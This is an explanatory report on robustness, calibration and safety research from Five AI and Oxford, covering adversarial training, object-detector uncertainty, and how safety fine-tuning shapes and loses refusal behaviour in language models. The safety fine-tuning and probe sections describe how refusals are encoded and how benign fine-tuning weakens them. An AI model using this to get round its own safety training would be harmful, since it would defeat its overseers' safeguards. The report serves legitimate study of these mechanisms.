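| AugMix | 96.40% | 90.02% | 85.90% | 91.30% |
| Five networks together | 96.75% | 78.32% | 85.59% | 97.53% |

RegMixup takes about 1.5 times as long to train as an ordinary network, whereas the group of five takes five times the computation. AugMix, which distorts the training images at random, did far better than RegMixup on corrupted images but worse on new photographs. Pinto and colleagues suspected that AugMix's distortions help with artificial damage in particular, even though they differ from the distortions in the test. A deployed system that scores well on simulated damage may therefore not do as well on natural changes.

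The gains were smaller on ImageNet. RegMixup raised accuracy from 76.6% to 77.7%, and from 2.8% to 6.0% on a set of especially hard photographs. AUROC for detecting unfamiliar objects rose only from 56.0% to 57.1%, which is too close to guessing for the network's uncertainty to be useful for flagging them.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

An engineer also has to choose a type of network. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. A transformer cuts the image into patches and uses self-attention, so the computation for each patch can use information from all the others. By 2022 most studies comparing the two had concluded that transformers were more robust. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) compared two networks of similar size and attributed the transformer's advantage under distribution shift to its attention-based design.

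In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) thought that comparisons of the robustness of convolutional networks and transformers were unfair. Some used outdated convolutional networks, and others trained both kinds of model the same way, which made one kind perform worse. They compared nine convolutional networks with four transformers, keeping each model's standard training recipe. All the models were pretrained on a large version of ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the usual one.

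The table shows the largest model from each of three families. Paired figures are accuracy and ECE, and the last column is AUROC for unfamiliar objects.

| Model | ImageNet | Drawings and other renderings | Hard photographs | Unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-XL (convolutional) | 86.6%, 2.4 | 66.0%, 2.9 | 61.1%, 7.5 | 90.0% |
| ViT-L (transformer) | 84.4%, 1.8 | 61.5%, 3.1 | 47.1%, 12.0 | 90.6% |
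| Swin-L (transformer) | 85.8%, 5.5 | 64.2%, 2.1 | 59.5%, 6.2 | 87.8% |

They found no clear winner. Both types also relied on the same shortcuts. In one experiment, the team joined a handwritten digit to a photograph so that either half was enough to identify the class. Randomising the photographs left accuracy above 95% for every model, but randomising the digits cut it to about 50%, no better than guessing. All the models, with or without self-attention, had relied on the digits, which were the easier half.

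Part of the transformers' earlier lead came from the choice of metric. On a common alternative to AUROC, ViT-L scored 64.6% at detecting unfamiliar objects and an older convolutional network scored 23.3%. When the team swapped which group counted as positive, a change that doesn't affect AUROC, their scores rose to 97.9% and 90.2%.

The comparison is good evidence that a network can be robust without self-attention. It can't show what makes ConvNeXt robust, because ConvNeXt borrows many components and training methods from transformers. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) supports the result, finding that convolutional networks with a few borrowed design elements could match or beat transformers under distribution shift.

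Pinto and colleagues also warned against relying on calibration alone. If 70 of 100 test cases are negative, a classifier that always answers "negative" with 70% confidence has an ECE of zero but misses every positive case. They reported a related problem on the drawings, where 12 of the 13 models tended to be more confident when wrong than when right, despite low ECE in several cases. That finding needs checking because, if confidence matches accuracy in each group of predictions with similar confidence, more confident predictions should be right more often, unless confidence hardly varies.

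### Adversarial training and catastrophic overfitting

An adversarial attack changes an image slightly in whatever way most increases the network's error. The usual defence is adversarial training, which attacks each training image and trains the network on the result. Strong attacks take many small steps, and ten steps make training about ten times as expensive as a single step. The cheap version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one:

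$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows how the error changes with each pixel, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed. A common limit is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

Single-step training can go well for a while and then collapse, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Within a few passes through the data, accuracy against multi-step attacks drops to zero, while accuracy against the single-step attack rises sharply. The error no longer changes smoothly around each image, so a single step stops finding the harmful changes. The network then trains on weak attacks and remains vulnerable to stronger ones.

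An earlier fix added a little random noise before the step, then clipped the total change back to $\epsilon$. It worked for small values of $\epsilon$ but failed for larger ones. In *Make Some Noise* (2022), de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues used stronger noise and dropped the clipping:

1. Add random noise $\eta$ to every pixel, usually up to $2\epsilon$ in either direction.
2. Take one FGSM step of size $\epsilon$ from the noisy image.
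3. Train on the result without clipping it back to within $\epsilon$ of the original.

Clipping had removed part of the attack, leaving something closer to plain noise. The strong noise also seems to keep the error changing smoothly. A rival method, GradAlign, enforces this directly but takes three times as much computation as FGSM. The team supports its explanation with plots and experiments, not a proof. Larger steps without noise still led to collapse, and noise without the attack gave little protection.

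The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon$ at 8/255, against a 50-step attack with ten restarts.

| Training method | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 86.4% | 0.0% | 1 |
| FGSM with weak noise and clipping | 84.1% | 46.1% | 1 |
| GradAlign | 81.9% | 48.1% | 3 |
| Noise-FGSM (the new method) | 80.6% | 48.1% | 1 |

The older fix worked at this setting. When the team trained with a limit of 12/255 but kept the test attack at 8/255, its accuracy under attack fell to 0%, while Noise-FGSM reached 50.2%. On ImageNet, with a limit of 6/255, the older fix scored 16.5% and Noise-FGSM 17.1%. Ten-step training still produced more robust networks, especially against larger changes.

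The saving over GradAlign is therefore real, but the protection is modest. Even the best networks in the table got more than half of the attacked images wrong. The tests also assume an attacker who can change every pixel slightly, so they provide little evidence about attacks such as a sticker on a road sign, which alters a few pixels heavily.

*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) credits Noise-FGSM with preventing catastrophic overfitting, but says many other fast methods can still suffer from it. According to *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), the problem remains a central obstacle and multi-step training is still the standard. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) used the unclipped step in a new method, which came within half a point of the best single-step methods on CIFAR-10. A control version with an ordinary FGSM step and noise only up to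 $\epsilon$ collapsed in one of three runs. This fits de Jorge's finding that removing the clipping isn't enough without strong noise.

Researchers still disagree about what causes catastrophic overfitting. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, where a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes it to a gradual drift in the weights.

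Sanyal's work was more theoretical. Large networks can memorise wrong labels in their training data with little loss of ordinary accuracy, which theorists call benign overfitting. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), by Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, proved that under certain conditions any classifier that fits such labels perfectly is open to attack, because many correctly labelled images lie close to a mislabelled one. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proved a stronger version, but its experiments suggested that natural labelling mistakes do less harm than random ones. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) showed that fitting noise can make a model severely vulnerable even when the true pattern in the data is robust.

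### Affiliations and funders

Dokania gave both Oxford and Five AI as his affiliations on all five papers. Each paper acknowledges Five AI, the Royal Academy of Engineering and public research grants, and Five AI lists all five among its publications. The doctoral funding came from other sources.

| Paper | Authors with a company affiliation | Doctoral funding named in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Focal loss | Five AI: Mukhoti, Golodetz, Torr, Dokania | Toyota Research Institute (Kulharia), Alan Turing Institute (Sanyal) |
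| RegMixup | Five AI: Dokania. Meta: Yang, Lim | European Space Agency (Pinto) |
| Convolutional networks and transformers | Five AI: Pinto, Dokania | European Space Agency (Pinto) |
| Make Some Noise | Five AI: Dokania. Naver Labs Europe: de Jorge, Volpi, Rogez | Naver Labs Europe (de Jorge) |
| Benign overfitting | Five AI: Dokania | Alan Turing Institute (Sanyal) |

Five AI's role is clearest in the focal loss paper, which grew out of Mukhoti's internship. Pinto's comparison of networks closely matches the subject of his internship, though the published version uses no driving images. He was already working on RegMixup when the internship began in June 2021, and he kept working on it until the internship ended in March 2022. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists workshop forerunners of both papers in 2021. Naver Labs has a stronger claim than Five AI to have influenced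 *Make Some Noise*, since it fully funded de Jorge's doctorate and employed two of his co-authors.

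## Research by interns and staff at Five AI

The classifiers in the doctoral papers give one label to a whole image. A driverless car also has to locate objects, so it needs an object detector, which draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class and a confidence score. Five AI's own researchers worked on detectors in 2023 and 2024.

### A test for self-aware detectors

An ordinary object detector gives an answer for every image, even one quite unlike its training data. In *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) thought this unsafe for driving and proposed a stricter test. A "self-aware" detector must first accept or reject the whole scene, so that it can call for human help when the scene is too unfamiliar. If it accepts, its confidence must match the quality of its bounding boxes.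 It must also keep working under distribution shift.

The test has a general version, for detectors trained on the everyday photographs of the COCO dataset, and a driving version, for detectors trained on street scenes. Each has 45,000 new images that contain familiar kinds of object and 110,000 that don't. The team also made three copies of every familiar image, with increasingly strong damage such as fog, blur or noise. A detector should accept the familiar images and their two less damaged copies, and reject the unfamiliar images. It may accept or reject the most damaged copies, because they may not contain enough information to judge.

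Detectors give a confidence for each box but none for the scene, so the team derived one. They subtracted each box's confidence from 1 and averaged the results for the three boxes with the highest confidence. A high average means that even these boxes have low confidence, and the detector rejects the scene. Averaging over all the boxes worked less well, because a detector may output up to 100 of them and most are noise. In the driving version, using only the top three raised one detector's AUROC for spotting unfamiliar images from 84.1% to 97.3%. To choose the cut-off without any unfamiliar images, the team blacked out the objects in ordinary ones.

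Confidence is also harder to define for a box than for a label, since a detector can name a pedestrian correctly and draw the box half a metre to the left. The usual measure of a box's position is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Oksuz and colleagues called a detector calibrated when, at every level of confidence,

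$$\text{confidence} = \text{precision} \times \text{average IoU of the correct boxes}$$

Precision is the share of boxes that are correct. If 80% of a group of boxes are correct and the correct ones have an average IoU of 0.75, the group's confidence should be 60%, the product of the two. The team's localisation-aware calibration error (LaECE) measures the gap between actual and ideal confidence, much as expected calibration error does for classifiers.

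The table shows the best detector's scores in each version, in percent. The two middle columns combine accuracy with calibration, and the overall score is a kind of average that any one weak part lowers sharply.

| Version | Accepting and rejecting | Familiar images | Damaged copies | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (Deformable DETR) | 88.9 | 41.7 | 29.6 | 43.5 |
| Driving (ATSS) | 85.8 | 43.5 | 30.8 | 44.7 |

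Oksuz and colleagues advised extra care before using such detectors where safety is critical. The low total scores were mostly due to poor accuracy. In the driving version, the best detector's calibration error on familiar images was 8.8%, but its error for missed objects, false alarms and badly placed boxes was 71.5%. That second error was 53.2% on images from the dataset it had trained on.

The high scores for rejecting scenes are less reassuring than they look because the unfamiliar images in the driving version were everyday photographs, wildlife pictures and house numbers, which are easy to tell from a street. In the general version, some unfamiliar images resembled the training photographs, and AUROC on those fell to about 85%. A strange road scene would probably be harder to reject than any of the unfamiliar images in the driving version.

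### Correcting confidence after training

A car's other software usually discards the detector's boxes if their confidence is below some cut-off, then tracks the remaining objects and plans around them. The car may therefore brake for something that isn't there if the detector is overconfident, or miss a real cyclist if it is underconfident.

By 2024, several groups had trained detectors specially to improve calibration and had reported that these beat simple corrections made after training. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) found that the simple corrections worked better. Selim Kuzucu did the work as an intern with Five AI's Oxford team and shared first authorship with Oksuz.

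Their main correction was isotonic regression, which uses held-out images to fit a curve from the detector's confidence to how good its boxes were. The curve can never go down. The detector stays the same, so the method takes very little compute. The table compares it on COCO with Cal-DETR, the best of the specially trained detectors. Detection calibration error compares confidence with precision alone, while LaECE also counts the position of the box. Lower is better for both.

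| Detector | Detection calibration error | LaECE |
|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR, uncorrected | 12.8 | 13.2 |
| Cal-DETR | 8.7 | 12.9 |
| Deformable DETR, corrected for precision | 1.3 | 15.7 |
| Deformable DETR, corrected for precision and position | 10.2 | 8.9 |

The correction therefore beat special training by 7.4 points on the usual measure. But that measure doesn't account for where the boxes are, and the same correction made LaECE worse than with no correction. When the team fitted the curve to LaECE instead, it beat Cal-DETR by 4.0 points, which is a better guide to what a car would gain.

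Earlier researchers had reached the wrong conclusion partly because they fitted the correction on images from a different dataset. When Kuzucu and colleagues did the same, isotonic regression scored 14.2, worse than no correction. The usual cut-off, which keeps boxes with a confidence above 0.30, also favoured Cal-DETR. At the other cut-offs, even temperature scaling did better than Cal-DETR.

In previous comparisons on Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes, researchers had trained the ordinary detector too briefly and on images that were too small. With longer training on larger images, its detection calibration error fell from 13.8 to 2.9, and Cal-DETR's fell from 8.4 to 4.0. The ordinary detector was then better calibrated than Cal-DETR and slightly more accurate.

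The team also tightened the 2023 definition. LaECE gives no credit to a box with an IoU below 0.5, so a box that overlapped a car by 0.48 should have had a confidence of zero. Kuzucu and colleagues made the target the IoU itself. By this measure, isotonic regression cut the error from 20.3 to 9.0 on Cityscapes, and from 18.5 to 10.0 on foggy versions of the scenes. On everyday photographs from a new source, however, it raised the error slightly, from 16.4 to 17.2. Kuzucu and colleagues expected this under a large distribution shift, because the correction was fitted only to familiar images. A car would still need a way to recognise when it has left familiar conditions, which is the purpose of the accept-or-reject step in the 2023 test.

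Both studies used recorded images, so neither measured whether better confidence leads to better driving. On both papers, every author, including Dokania, listed Five AI as their only affiliation.

### What safety fine-tuning changes inside a model

Jain's internship had no such direct link to driving. Jain and colleagues studied what safety fine-tuning changes inside a chatbot. Safety fine-tuning is usually the last stage of training, in which a model that can already predict text and follow instructions learns to refuse harmful requests.

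Whether a request is harmful depends on the task and its object together. "Design a bomb" is harmful, but "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are not. Real language mixes these elements in too many ways to control, so the team invented a small artificial language in which they could vary each one separately:

1. A set of grammar rules generates a string of 15 to 25 symbols, which stands for the object.
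2. Two task symbols go in front. Each stands for a fixed rule that replaces every symbol in the string with another, and the model has to apply both.
3. The grammar has two families of objects. During safety fine-tuning, eight of the ten tasks in use are safe with the first family and two are unsafe. With the second family, two are safe and eight are unsafe.
4. For a safe input, the right answer is the transformed string. For an unsafe one, it is a single "null" symbol repeated throughout, which stands for a refusal.

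The model can't learn to refuse just by detecting a bad task or a bad object, since most tasks are safe with one family and unsafe with the other.

The team compared three methods of safety fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning minimises only $\ell(y^+)$, the model's error on the preferred answer. Unlearning minimises $\ell(y^+) - \gamma\,\ell(y^-)$, where $\ell(y^-)$ is the error on the unwanted answer, so it also pushes the model away from that answer, and $\gamma$ sets how hard. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both answers too, but measures each against the model as it was before safety fine-tuning. After training with any of the three methods, the model followed at least 98% of safe instructions and refused at least 99% of ordinary unsafe ones.

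To find what had changed, Jain and colleagues took a layer's weights after safety fine-tuning and subtracted its weights from the instruction-following stage:

$$\Delta W = W_{ST} - W_{IT}$$

If $a$ is the list of numbers that enters the layer, the new output is the old output plus a correction:

$$W_{ST}\,a = W_{IT}\,a + \Delta W a$$

The correction was close to zero for safe inputs, so the layer processed them almost as before. For unsafe inputs it was much larger and pointed mostly in directions that the old weights hardly ever produced, so these inputs ended up in a different region from safe ones. The correction pointed in those directions far more than it did when the team simply continued the ordinary instruction training.

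These two clusters were clearest in the deeper layers and were further apart after DPO and unlearning than after supervised fine-tuning. About 62% of the unsafe cluster's total spread lay along its strongest direction, compared with 12% for the safe cluster. Safety fine-tuning had pulled the unsafe inputs towards a single line but changed the safe ones little.

The team then tested whether $\Delta W$ was responsible. They set the weights to $W_{IT} + \alpha\,\Delta W$ and raised $\alpha$ from 0 (the old model) to 1 (the new one). The clusters moved apart as $\alpha$ grew. Raising $\alpha$ above 1 made the supervised model's refusals more robust without harming its performance on safe inputs. This is better evidence than the clusters alone, because the team changed the weights directly and saw the behaviour change.

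Safety fine-tuning also made the model's output less sensitive to small changes in unsafe inputs. The measure of sensitivity is common in research on adversarial robustness, the subject of Sanyal's earlier theoretical work. The model represents inputs that defeat the training much as it represents safe ones, so the correction barely affects them.

The model in these experiments had about three million parameters and used 12 task symbols. The single null symbol may also explain part of the 62%. Every refusal repeated that symbol, and the team averaged the model's internal numbers over its answer, so the averages for refusals were likely to cluster somewhat under any training method. Real refusals vary more, though they often begin alike.

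Jain and colleagues therefore checked their results on Meta's Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, using about 500 safe and 500 unsafe prompts. They wrote some by hand and generated the rest with GPT-4. The chat versions of both models separated safe from unsafe prompts in a similar way. This supports the account, but the comparison was less controlled than in the small model, because the team compared each chat model with its pretrained version, which lacked instruction training as well as safety training.

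Seven people wrote the paper. Jain, Oksuz and Joy gave only Five AI as their affiliation, and Torr gave only Oxford. Ekdeep Singh Lubana was at the University of Michigan and Harvard, and Sanyal had moved to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the University of Copenhagen. According to the acknowledgements, the US National Science Foundation and NTT Research supported Lubana, and a British government fellowship and the Royal Academy of Engineering supported Torr. Five AI isn't mentioned there, but it hosted Jain and employed Oksuz and Joy, so it presumably paid much of the cost.

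### Later evidence on newer language models

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) reports no sign of a part of the weights that handles only safety. The study compares the main directions of the weight changes from three kinds of training: training for safety, training on harmful answers and training on mathematics problems. These directions overlapped heavily, and the safety change was closer to the mathematics change than to the change from harmful answers.

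This is evidence against reading Jain's result to mean that $\Delta W$ is a separate safety component that an engineer could lock or repair. It doesn't contradict the narrower finding that $\Delta W$ acts more on unsafe inputs, since the same directions in the weights could serve several purposes.

The separation of safe and unsafe inputs has held up better. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied eight newer chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data are harmless, and the team wanted to know whether such a model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

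They trained linear probes on each original model to tell the two kinds of request apart, then applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the last word or symbol of the request, the probes worked as well as before in every version (AUROC of at least 99.8%), even those that now complied with most harmful requests. Forgetting of the kind Mukhoti found in image models therefore doesn't explain the weaker refusals.

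The change appeared slightly later, at the last position before the answer begins. There, models whose refusals had weakened kept a median of 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87% for models whose refusals had held. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless ones, and they had moved further in models whose refusals had weakened more.

Jain's team had also examined the point where the model produces the first symbol of its answer, and the results are fairly consistent. In both studies, a model refuses when it separates harmful requests from others at that point. But Cao and colleagues show that separation earlier in the processing isn't enough, a distinction missing from Jain's account. Cao and colleagues also didn't examine $\Delta W$, and a probe only shows that information is present, not that the model uses it. The clusters therefore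 have good support in newer models, but the evidence for how the weights create them still comes mainly from the small model and the two Llama checks.

### The move to driving models

By 2025 the team worked mainly on driving with foundation models, which was also the main subject of the company's internship adverts. *Foundation Models for Trajectory Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Oksuz, Buburuzan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 methods for planning a car's path over the next few seconds. Its authors, from Five AI and Bosch, included Dokania and his newest doctoral student, Alexandru Buburuzan. Buburuzan had already co-written a paper on Five AI's list in 2024, before Dokania began to list him as a student.

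Older systems pass information between separate modules that, for example, find objects, predict their movement and plan. In 22 of the 37 methods, a foundation model fine-tuned on driving data does the planning. It takes in camera images, and usually the car's speed and route, and outputs a series of points for the car to follow. In the other 15, the foundation model guides a separate planner. Some of these use it only during training, so it doesn't slow the system down on the road.

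Speed is a serious obstacle for the rest. A car usually needs to process 10 to 30 images a second. Orion, which has over seven billion parameters, processed 0.8. SimLingo, which has about one billion, processed 3.6, or 0.8 when it wrote out its reasoning first. Writing each coordinate as text, one character at a time, slows some models further.

Fine-tuning for driving can also damage a model's general understanding. The team showed the model SimLingo is built on a picture of cows on a road and asked whether it was safe to drive. It answered that cows were crossing and suggested letting them pass. After fine-tuning, SimLingo replied, "No, the current route is not too busy," without mentioning the cows. Oksuz and colleagues suggested that this might be the forgetting Mukhoti had described, and called for a thorough analysis. One picture can't show how common the problem is, but it connects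 the doctoral work on forgetting to a practical fault in a driving model.

The review also cites the detector studies as evidence that performance drops under distribution shift. Every model in the review that could act on a passenger's instructions had been trained and driven only in the CARLA simulator, so nobody knew how well it would drive on real roads. Such a model must also refuse some instructions. The team gives the example of a passenger who tells the car to crash into the vehicle in front, which extends Jain's question about refusals to driving.

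It was also hard to tell which design choices helped. SimLingo scored over 85 on a simulated driving test and Orion scored 77.7, but SimLingo was trained on more than 200 hours of video and Orion on about seven. Outsiders could rarely find out by repeating the work, because all the code and data had been released for only five of the 37 methods, and some of that had limits on commercial use. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the review by Oksuz and colleagues in 2026.
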